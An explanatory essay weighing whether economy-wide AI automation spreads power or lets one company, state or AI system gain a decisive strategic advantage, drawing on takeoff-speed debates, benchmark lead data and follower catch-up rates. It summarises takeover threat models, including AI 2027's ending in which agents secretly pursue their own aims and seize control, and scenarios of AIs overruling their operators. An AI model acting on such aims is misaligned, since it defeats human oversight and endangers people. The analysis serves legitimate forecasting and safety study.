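# Whether economy-wide AI automation spreads power or lets one actor dominate

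## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Economists, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about who would hold power if AI systems did most of the work. Some expect one company, state or AI system to dominate the others. Others expect AI to change the world through *broad automation*, in which AI takes over ordinary work across most industries, not just research. They infer that power would stay spread among many companies, states and AI systems. Some of them believe this even though they forecast *explosive growth*, in which world output grows by roughly 30% a year or more, about ten times faster than today.

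The outcome proponents expect is usually called *multipolar*, meaning that several actors hold comparable power and none can overrule all the others. Much of the reasoning for expecting it developed in response to the view that a single project would win.

### A single project pulls ahead

In this scenario, an AI project builds systems that can do AI research. Those systems help build better ones, which do better research in turn, and the project's ordinary lead over competitors grows until nobody can challenge it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other means large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. That actor could then form a *singleton*, his term for a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making.

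Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the time and place. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The standard is also demanding, because being able to wreck the world is not the same as controlling it, and control may require safety from every present and future attack.

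The lead a project needs depends on the speed of *takeoff*, the transition from AI having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom classes a takeoff as fast if it lasts minutes or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. If takeoff lasts days, a project a few months ahead finishes it before any rival starts, so the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* treats a lead of months as possibly long enough to stop every competitor.

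The best-known recent version is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a series of AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. During 2027 the agents overtake its best programmers and then its best researchers. A Chinese project steals one of the models and stays a few months behind. The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain continues at full speed with agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and AI systems eventually take control and kill off humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems it can oversee, which leaves a small committee of executives and officials in charge of the world's most powerful technology. Robots and automated factories spread through the economy in both endings, but by then the competition in AI research has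 largely determined who is in control.

### AI spreads job by job

The economist Robin Hanson made an early, detailed case against this picture in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson began with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. UberTool sells almost nothing and uses its improvements in-house to make further improvements, until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated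 the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding a few years later. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that small insights usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the point, because Engelbart's tools left the inventor's brain unchanged, while an AI that redesigns itself improves the thing that does the improving. Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, in the same volume, loosely expresses this difference with two equations. Ordinary progress resembles *y = f(t)*, where a roughly constant effort produces results over time. Self-improvement resembles *dy/dt = f(y)*, where the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. Similarly, someone who spends the interest on a bond every year collects a total that grows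 linearly, while someone who reinvests it has wealth that grows exponentially. Yudkowsky thought an AI might go from weak to world-dominating in weeks, though he added that his argument would hold equally well if it took two years. Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive, because anyone can pick two quantities that speed each other up, leave out diminishing returns and everything else, and get a curve that goes to infinity. He thought a real takeoff would need a loop much stronger than all the effects that damp it.

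Hanson guessed that machine intelligence could cut the doubling time of the world economy to between a week and a month, but he doubted that one project would pull far ahead of the others. He called this question of "locality" the real sticking point. If AI systems get better mostly by accumulating *content*, the many small modules of knowledge and skill, and developers share standards and much of that content, then the AI sector as a whole might grow very quickly without any single project pulling far ahead. For one project to pull ahead, *architecture* (the few most basic design features) would have to matter a great deal, and the project would have to find powerful architectural insights in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson considered even that nowhere near enough.

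Hanson also listed conditions that widen or narrow the winner's lead in a technological contest. The lead widens if earlier wins help with later ones, if the first to arrive can easily seize and hold a valuable resource, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows if firms need inputs from one another, if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if each can settle in a different niche. Hanson put the origin of life at one extreme, since our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other. Farming and industry produced far less lopsided results, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. The list gives reasons both for and against expecting a runaway winner, and Hanson's confidence came instead from his reading of how AI research had gone up to 2008.

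Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky objected that it is far easier to argue that AIs will not zoom ahead of each other than that AIs as a collective will not zoom ahead of humans. This objection has stayed relevant longer than much of the rest of the debate. Hanson answered that AIs would hesitate to push humans out because doing so could endanger the shared institutions AIs would rely on to keep the peace among themselves. So even in 2008, "no single winner" and "humans keep their place" were separate claims, and the evidence about leaks and shared standards applied only to the first.

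Ten years later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano shifted attention to what the world would look like on the way to very powerful AI. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. Before very powerful AI arrives, there would therefore be AI slightly less powerful than that, which would already bring almost as much economic growth and military capability. Under his test for this "slow takeoff", quoted by AI Impacts, world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

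Even a "slow takeoff" is fast by Christiano's definition, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. That means growth of about 19% a year, followed by growth of 100%. If he is right that takeoff will be slow, a project close to a breakthrough will face many systems nearly as strong as its own and can no longer count on surprise. But the test measures only total output, which could double in four years even if one country produced most of the increase.

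Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether advanced AI had to take the form of an agent. In his slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he reasoned that research and development consists of tasks, and that automating them leads to technology that improves technology. Eventually, this produces a set of AI services able to do any task, including developing new services. His full report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), placed this recursive improvement in "distributed systems" and contrasted it with self-improvement inside one opaque agent. He argued that a system of many agents is not equivalent to a single agent, and that collusion among them is fragile and easy to disrupt. He also recognized that services could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent.

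Drexler's term "distributed" describes how the parts of a technical system fit together, regardless of who owns them. A single company could own the entire catalogue of services, so a distributed system does not necessarily spread power.

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the fullest economic case for the second picture. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett wrote the 2025 essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They were replying to industry leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who tend to describe AI's benefits as faster science.

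The argument starts from growth accounting. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and official statistics attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to private research and development. Public research may add about as much again, which would bring research's share of the growth to roughly a fifth. Capital accumulation explains around half. Labour in general is a much bigger target for automation than research. American firms spend about twenty times more on it than on research labour, and a 1% increase in labour input raises output by about 0.6%, perhaps five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. According to the argument, automating the work the economy pays most for would make the economy larger, and it could then reinvest its output. With increasing returns to scale (output grows more than in proportion to inputs), growth might then be at least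 ten times faster than today.

The essay's other main argument is that research is hard to automate. Epoch AI judged that only six of the fourteen tasks in a medical scientist's job, and only one of the five most important, require nothing beyond abstract reasoning. By the time AI can do the whole job, it should be able to do most other jobs too. However, medical science fits this argument better than AI research does, because AI research doesn't involve lab work such as handling tissue samples. AI research is also the kind that matters most for the single-project picture. The essay discusses it separately and considers an explosion driven by software alone unlikely.

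The conclusion is that AI takeoff will be "diffuse and salient". *Diffuse* means that automation occurs widely and transforms a large share of the economy. *Salient* means that most people will notice, because AI will displace many workers before it brings explosive growth. Epoch AI calls this process a "general automation explosion".

### What it takes to get from diffuse effects to spread power

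Those definitions describe where work changes and who sees it change, not who holds power. A technology can be used everywhere and still have very few suppliers. Electricity reached nearly every workplace in the rich countries during the twentieth century, and most customers bought it from the one company that served their area. Economic value is also a poor measure of strategic importance. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a small part of the American economy of the 1940s.

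Epoch AI's simulation of AI automation, *GATE* (2025), shows that a model can forecast growth without addressing whether automation spreads or concentrates power. The model is solved for a benevolent planner who maximises the consumption of one representative household. This avoids arbitrary choices about market structure, which the paper leaves to later work. The simplification is reasonable for studying growth, but a model with one planner and one household cannot show one actor dominating others.

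Other writers do take the further step. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam forecasts a "plural, multi-polar AI world". His evidence is that the top place on AI benchmarks changed hands fourteen times in twelve months, and that *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the best proprietary ones by perhaps three months. These are signs of fierce rivalry, though only four companies took turns at the top.

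To turn a forecast of diffuse effects into a forecast of spread power, one has to add something like the following premises.

1. **Leads stay small.** No developer or country gets far enough ahead to act before the others can respond.
2. **Followers catch up.** Knowledge and models reach competitors by sale, copying, staff movement or theft, and they arrive in time to matter.
3. **AI instances do not act as one.** An *instance* is one running copy of a model. Copies at work in different firms must serve different interests and must not combine.
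4. **Trade pays better than conquest.** The strongest actors gain more from dealing with the weaker ones than from seizing what they have.
5. **No feedback overturns the first four.** Neither automated research, nor reinvested profits, nor sheer scale turns a modest advantage into a permanent one.

Broad automation gives some support to several of these. A developer that sells its models to the whole economy exposes them to imitators and comes to depend on suppliers and customers. But broad automation also counts against the third premise, because it may put copies of the same few models into every workplace, bank and ministry.

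A lead of a few months matters more the faster economies grow. At 30% annual growth, an economy six months ahead of an otherwise identical one is about 14% larger, but at Hanson's monthly doubling it is 64 times larger. At that rate, even if followers matched every step after a constant delay, the leader could still build far more at any given moment.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. If law and trade remain strong, very unequal wealth need not become domination, and the size of leads matters less. If followers always catch up quickly, a large lead does harm only to the extent that its owner uses it before they do. The fifth premise is different because it requires the absence of something, and no list of past technologies that spread can rule out a feedback that those technologies lacked.

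### Power over what, and in whose hands

"Power" in these arguments can mean a share of the market for AI, a share of the world's output, or the ability to coerce others. The holder can be a company, a state or an AI system, and concentration looks different depending on the kind of power and who holds it.

| Holder | Market share | Share of output | Capacity to coerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | One developer sells most AI services | One firm's automated operations produce much of world output | A firm can disable its rivals or defy the courts |
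| State | One country's companies supply most of the world's AI | One country produces most of world output | One country can disarm or subdue the others |
| AI system | Copies of one model do most automated work | AI systems control most productive assets | AI systems can overrule the people who run them |

The argument can hold in one case and fail in another. Suppose one developer sells 80% of all AI services, and those services make up 5% of world output. The developer dominates its market, but it takes in only 4% of the world's income, which is roughly the size of the German or Japanese economy and far smaller than the American or Chinese one. Now suppose five developers each hold a fifth of the market, and all five keep their staff and data centres in the same country. No company dominates, but that country's government can give orders to the whole industry. If a thousand firms rent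 the same model, ownership of the firms is widely dispersed, but whether power is also dispersed depends on how the copies of the model behave.

Naam cites an estimate that in mid-2025 consumers got roughly $14 of value for every dollar of revenue AI companies earned, and he expects most of the gains to keep going to users. But a household can benefit greatly from a service without having any say over the company that provides it.

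Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage covers only coercion. Much of the evidence for dispersion consists of market shares and benchmark rankings, which are relevant to that definition only if one can also explain how commercial strength does or doesn't turn into force. Yudkowsky's objection applies to every row of the table because it sets all AI systems together against all humans. Companies could balance one another, and so could states, while people lost control of both.

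## Rivalry among leading developers and how large a lead would be decisive

If leads stay small, a developer could keep coming first without ever dominating, because it would have little time to make each advantage permanent. Suppose a *frontier developer*, a company that trains models at or near the best current capability, builds a system that could undercut every competitor or break into every network. If its nearest rival will have a comparable system six weeks later, the leader has only those six weeks to secure its position. Customers who dislike its terms can wait and then switch, and governments and other companies can use the rival's nearly equal systems to defend themselves.

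But six weeks is only a small gap if technology doesn't change much in six weeks.

### How a lead of months could be worth decades

Kokotajlo (2019), who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a short lead could be decisive. He accepted Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with continuous growth spread among many projects. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

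His argument starts with the claim that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. If technology moves 10 times faster, changes that used to take 30 years take 3. If it moves 100 times faster, they take 0.3 years, or less than four months. At that speed, a project with a 0.3-year lead would be as far ahead as a country with a 30-year lead in the industrial era.

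Kokotajlo used a toy model to answer the common objection that a project could gain a decisive lead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project either publishes or hoards its innovations, and can use everything public plus its own private stock. Suppose the world has published 1,000 innovations, the leader is hoarding 50 and the runner-up 30. The leader can then use 1,050 and the runner-up 1,030, even if the other projects together discover far more than the leader does. If having more innovations also helps a project find new ones, the gap of 20 grows.

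A developer that hoards its technology needs secrecy and money. Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks or budget pressure to speed up 10 to 100 times along with technology, because people and institutions would still work at about their current pace. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but took four years longer than the United States to make its first bomb. DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept paying. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought secrets leaked much more easily from an entire economy than from an AI project. He imagined the leading companies "going quiet" and relying on outside funding while they used everyone else's published research.

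The assumption about money seems weaker than the one about secrecy. In an economy growing that fast, backers who could afford the leading project one year might be relatively poor the next, because rivals that sold their technology would reinvest the proceeds. A company can partly avoid this problem by selling access to its models while keeping its methods secret.

Kokotajlo's scenario also contains an arithmetic slip. Leaks cut the leader's advantage from a year to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months equals 5 to 50 years. It reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

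### Whether thirty years was ever enough

Kokotajlo took the 30-year threshold mainly from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, by which he meant that one new ship could defeat all the old ones combined. In a dogfight with planes built 30 years earlier, only ammunition would limit how many the newer planes could shoot down. Small, technologically advanced countries regularly beat sprawling empires in the colonial era.

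In his boldest comparison, he imagined sending all of Germany from 1939 back to 1910. He guessed that it would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910 on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90% of the time.

Readers objected that the German army of 1939 would run out of fuel if it fought in 1910. Germany depended on foreign trade and lacked the reserves of fuel and munitions to complete a conquest. The industries of 1910 could not have produced enough supplies of the quality it needed, so the tanks would have advanced quickly and then stopped. Perhaps Germany could have seized western Europe's factories and converted them within a year or two, but then the outcome would depend on industrial capacity and time as well as on better weapons. An AI project with brilliant designs and no factories to build them would have a similar problem.

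Other cases also suggest that thirty years may be too low a threshold. The battleship *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, outclassed every other warship, but Germany already had the shipyards to build a comparable ship and put one into service within about three years. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, most of the serious weapons there were left over from a war that had ended in 1989. American forces and their allies drove the Taliban from power within months, but the Taliban returned to power twenty years later. Better weapons can win battles without giving the winner lasting control, and Bostrom's definition requires complete world domination.

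### The step Kokotajlo withdrew

Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) withdrew a claim from his 2019 essay, that a leader would have a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for a few years as progress accelerated. He considered the flaw serious enough to recommend leaving the essay out of a retrospective on 2019 posts. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a world of accelerating progress, and that leads of this length are reasonably common and could occur in AI.

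He confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 100 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals gain 100 ideas a year, the leader is one year ahead. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, so a lead of 100 ideas lasts only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that its rivals lack.

Kokotajlo compared projects that hoard all their discoveries to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The gap in metres grows slightly, while the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Keeping a 3-year lead throughout the takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning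 a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

In the discussion under the review, he said the corrected argument led to something close to the opposite conclusion, at least to the extent that many projects share in the progress. But he still thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage. He added that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company might take over the American government through lobbying and activism, without fighting it. His model seemed to conflict with his reading of history, in which rapid takeovers had happened many times. He tentatively guessed that a decisive advantage was more likely this time than in the past.

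Whether a leading company keeps its lead depends mostly on where its progress comes from. If it relies on public research, its lead shrinks as everyone speeds up, but it could keep its lead if its own AI systems produce most of its progress. This is one reason automated research matters so much to this debate.

### How close the leading developers are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. In July 2026, Epoch AI used it to measure how long each top model had stayed in the lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 16 more models had taken the lead by June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

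The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets the record as evidence of much fiercer competition. That seems right, but the index counts leads by model, and a new leader sometimes replaced one from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98. The index counts these as two leads, although OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row. The seven-week median therefore makes the companies look closer together than they were.

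But the scores at the top are very close. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In Epoch AI's July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even when its own data have not.

Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so one point equals about three and a half weeks of progress. The uncertainty range around each of the two scores is 11 or 12 points wide, or roughly nine months of progress. Some of that uncertainty affects both models equally and would cancel in a comparison, but a gap of a third of a point is still too small to show which model was better.

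The leaders remained close in the autumn. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released within ten days. Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 at 20% less than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, part of what *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) calls the industry's price wars. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2.

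Which company led depended on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its intelligence index. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first on a set of tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but judged it bad at software engineering.

### What a seven-week lead would be worth

If technology advanced 10 times faster than normal and leads still lasted seven weeks, each lead would equal 70 weeks of ordinary progress, or about 1.3 years. At 100 times normal speed, it would equal about 13 years.

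The lead between countries can also be measured in months. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14.

| Lead | Length | Worth at 10 times normal speed | Worth at 100 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median top model since GPT-4 | 7 weeks | 1.3 years | 13 years |
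| o1 | 98 days | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| OpenAI with o1-mini and then o1 | 194 days | 5.3 years | 53 years |
| United States over China, on average | 7 months | 5.8 years | 58 years |
| GPT-4 | 352 days | 9.6 years | 96 years |

If technology and output accelerate together, explosive growth implies technological progress at roughly 10 times normal speed. At that speed, none of these leads comes close to the 30 years that Kokotajlo's argument requires. At 100 times normal speed, the median lead is still less than half of that, but OpenAI's six-month run and the American lead over China both exceed 30 years. Close competition among American companies would then do little to help China, which could be decades behind all of them. Even open-weight models, which Epoch AI puts four months behind, would be about 33 years behind.

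The table assumes that leads keep their present length in calendar time, which Kokotajlo's correction gives a reason to doubt. If the leader's stock of private ideas stays the same size instead, a seven-week lead shrinks to five days when progress is 10 times faster and to half a day when it is 100 times faster, and it still equals only seven weeks of progress at the ordinary pace. The truth could lie anywhere between these cases, depending on how much each company discovers for itself and keeps secret. Leads like today's would become decisive only if progress sped up far more than tenfold and companies kept most of their discoveries secret.

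### What the index leaves out

Epoch AI measures leads from release dates, which largely leaves out models that companies have built but not released. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes how Anthropic's partners used one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix software flaws before its public release. In June 2026, 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Anthropic gave its partners early access for defence, but a developer with other aims could have kept the model, and the flaws it found, to itself.

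Outsiders have little way to measure these private leads. In November 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic's progress. According to Globaia, METR's capability trend was higher than a figure Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Kokotajlo's model predicts this kind of secrecy. But if every company withholds its best model for about as long, the gaps between companies may be no larger than the public record suggests.

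A higher score also doesn't always mean more usable power. Developers can inflate their scores by optimising for particular benchmarks. They also need enough chips to run many copies of a model, and often equipment and legal permission before those copies can do much. Because of safeguards, two customers with equally intelligent models may be able to do very different things with them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, and TecAdmin notes that Anthropic limits who can use it.

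An average measure of capability can also miss a dangerous strength in one area. Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* argues that a relatively small edge in one crucial capability could be decisive, especially where attack is easier than defence. Its example is an AI that is better at biological warfare than humanity is at defending against it, but only moderately skilled in logistics and production. The AI would need those other skills to rebuild after an attack. If it destroyed civilisation while relying on power stations run by people, it would lose its own electricity. Broad automation would gradually weaken that constraint, since power stations and factories would need fewer people to run them.

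## How followers copy leaders, and how fast

An AI developer loses its lead when someone else builds, buys or steals an equally capable system. That someone is often a *fast follower*, a developer that matches the leader's capability some months later and at lower cost. Whether followers catch up soon enough to matter depends on what they can copy and how quickly the price of a given capability falls.

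### What followers can copy

Published methods are the easiest thing to copy. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper that anyone could read. Google had far more money and computing power than any start-up, but OpenAI and Anthropic used the design to overtake it. The philosopher Goldstein and the legal scholar Salib cite this in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) as evidence that newcomers can win.

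Employees who leave a lab take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Anthropic's founders, for example, already knew how to train large models when they left OpenAI. Benchmark scores don't measure this know-how, so it is hard to say how much it reduces a leader's advantage.

A follower can also learn from a leader through *distillation*, which means putting many questions to the leader's stronger model and training its own model on the answers. This can greatly reduce the *compute*, or amount of calculation, needed for training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. However, DistilBERT's makers had direct access to the original model, while a company that distils a competitor's model usually sees only the text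 it produces.

Followers don't need to reproduce an open-weight model, because they can start from the model itself. Theft lets them do the same with a model whose owner restricts access. In 2023, Meta shared the parameters of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly. A thief pays nothing for training and faces almost no delay, but gets only one model, and has to steal the next one or learn to build it to keep up.

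### Why a slightly worse model costs far less

Goldstein and Salib wrote their essay to answer legal scholars who expect the AI industry to become a natural monopoly. They accept that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but argue that training one just as good six months later is cheap and will probably remain so indefinitely.

Followers can stay close to the leader partly because a model's error falls slowly as training compute grows. In its simplest form, the relationship is a power law, *L = aC⁻ᵅ*, where *L* is the error, *C* is compute, and *a* and *α* are constants. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that *α* was about 0.05 for language models. At that value, halving the error takes about a million times more compute, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute ends up with an error only about 12% higher. However, this is the error in predicting text,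 and a small difference in it can mean that one model finishes a job while another gets stuck halfway.

The other reason is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Goldstein and Salib cite an Epoch AI estimate that training costs halve every eight months. They point out that if the cost of laying railway track had halved that often in the nineteenth century, a rival could have built the same line four years later for a sixty-fourth of the price.

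But the essay also cites a second Epoch AI finding, that the training cost of the largest models doubles every eight months. Matching last year's best model gets cheaper even as training a new best model gets more expensive, so imitation can be cheap while only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier models. Imitation does limit how long those companies can charge monopoly prices, because they can do so only for tasks that no open-weight model can yet perform.

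The essay's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Critics replied that this figure leaves out the cost of the research needed to find the cheaper method. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now build a model like V3 for about $5 million. Their answer holds for a company content with V3's capabilities, but a company that wants to lead still has to pay for the research.

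### A formula for catching up

Suppose the leader trained its model with *k* times as much compute as a follower can afford, and that better software divides the compute needed for any given capability by *g* every year. The follower can afford to match the model once *gᵗ = k*, which gives a waiting time in years of

*t* = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 2.1 years if *g* is 3, 1.3 years if it is 6, and 0.6 years if it is 60. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs twice as long in each case.

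V3 provides a rough test of the formula. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V3 with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute. At an improvement rate of 3x a year, the formula predicts a delay of 20 months, and the actual delay was 21. But V3 scored seven points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so DeepSeek could have matched GPT-4 with less compute or at an earlier date. The true rate was therefore probably higher than 3x a year.

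The formula gives the time a follower needs to match the leader's present model, and by then the leader will have a better one. It also holds the follower's compute constant. If both companies triple their compute every year and software also improves 3x a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute matches that model in about one year instead of 2.1, and then stays about a year behind.

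If ten years of software progress arrived in one, and followers got all of it, a delay of 2.1 years would shrink to about eleven weeks. The same effect led Kokotajlo to withdraw his claim about leaders keeping their leads. Secret improvements lengthen the delay. One that makes the leader's training ten times more efficient is equivalent to ten times the compute, and with progress at 3x a year, it sets followers back another 2.1 years.

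### Why estimates of software progress differ so much

The older standard estimate of efficiency gains is about 3x a year. It covers 2012 to 2023 and only *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests. Its estimates of efficiency gains are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

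The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates much faster rates for 2023 to 2025. Its author picked a series of capability levels, found the models that had reached each level with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through those models to measure how fast the compute requirement fell. The median line gives 16x a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60x. The author's forecast for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. Across that interval, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need between five months and more than three years to reach the leader's current capability.

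With so few models on each line, one inefficient model can change the slope a lot. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Less than seven months later, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with about one eighty-sixth of that compute. This pair alone implies a gain of more than 3,000x a year, mostly because Grok 4 was so inefficient. In the replies to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, the author defends the result by pointing out that the lines still give 16x to 26x a year at capability levels without such models.

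Other researchers fit a statistical model to all the data at once. A few odd cases distort the result less this way, but it depends on the model's assumptions. One common assumption is that all developers have equally good software at a given time. According to Epoch AI, dropping it could cut the estimated rate by as much as a factor of nine. Published estimates range from 1.1x to 300x a year, and none fully captures *post-training*, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and carry out tasks.

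Researchers also disagree about the source of the gains. If many of the gains come from better training data, including other models' answers, followers improve quickly partly because leaders sell access to models that followers can distill. Some innovations also help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A follower with less compute would then gain less from the same idea and need longer than the formula predicts. These experiments were tiny by modern standards, so it isn't clear how far the pattern extends.

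The Epoch AI essay gives its author's personal best guess of 10x a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. At 10x, the follower with a tenth of the compute needs one year.

### How far behind followers are

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test favours followers, because it counts an open-weight model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of many trials that re-estimate the scores from resampled results. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. The average gap of 8 points supports the longer figure, since the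 top score rises by about 15 points a year.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

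Two assessments by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found similar or longer lags. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model level with GPT-5.2, a model six months older. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind the US frontier.

*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks to measure the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same. The lag is four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

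| Measurement | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | Best open-weight model each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Digital Watch on CAISI's overall measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | Leading open-weight models | 4–6 months |
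| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | Leading open-weight models | 8–10 months |

Differences between scores on public and private tests suggest that followers tune their models to questions they can see. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When CAISI ran a well-known public coding test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 90%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

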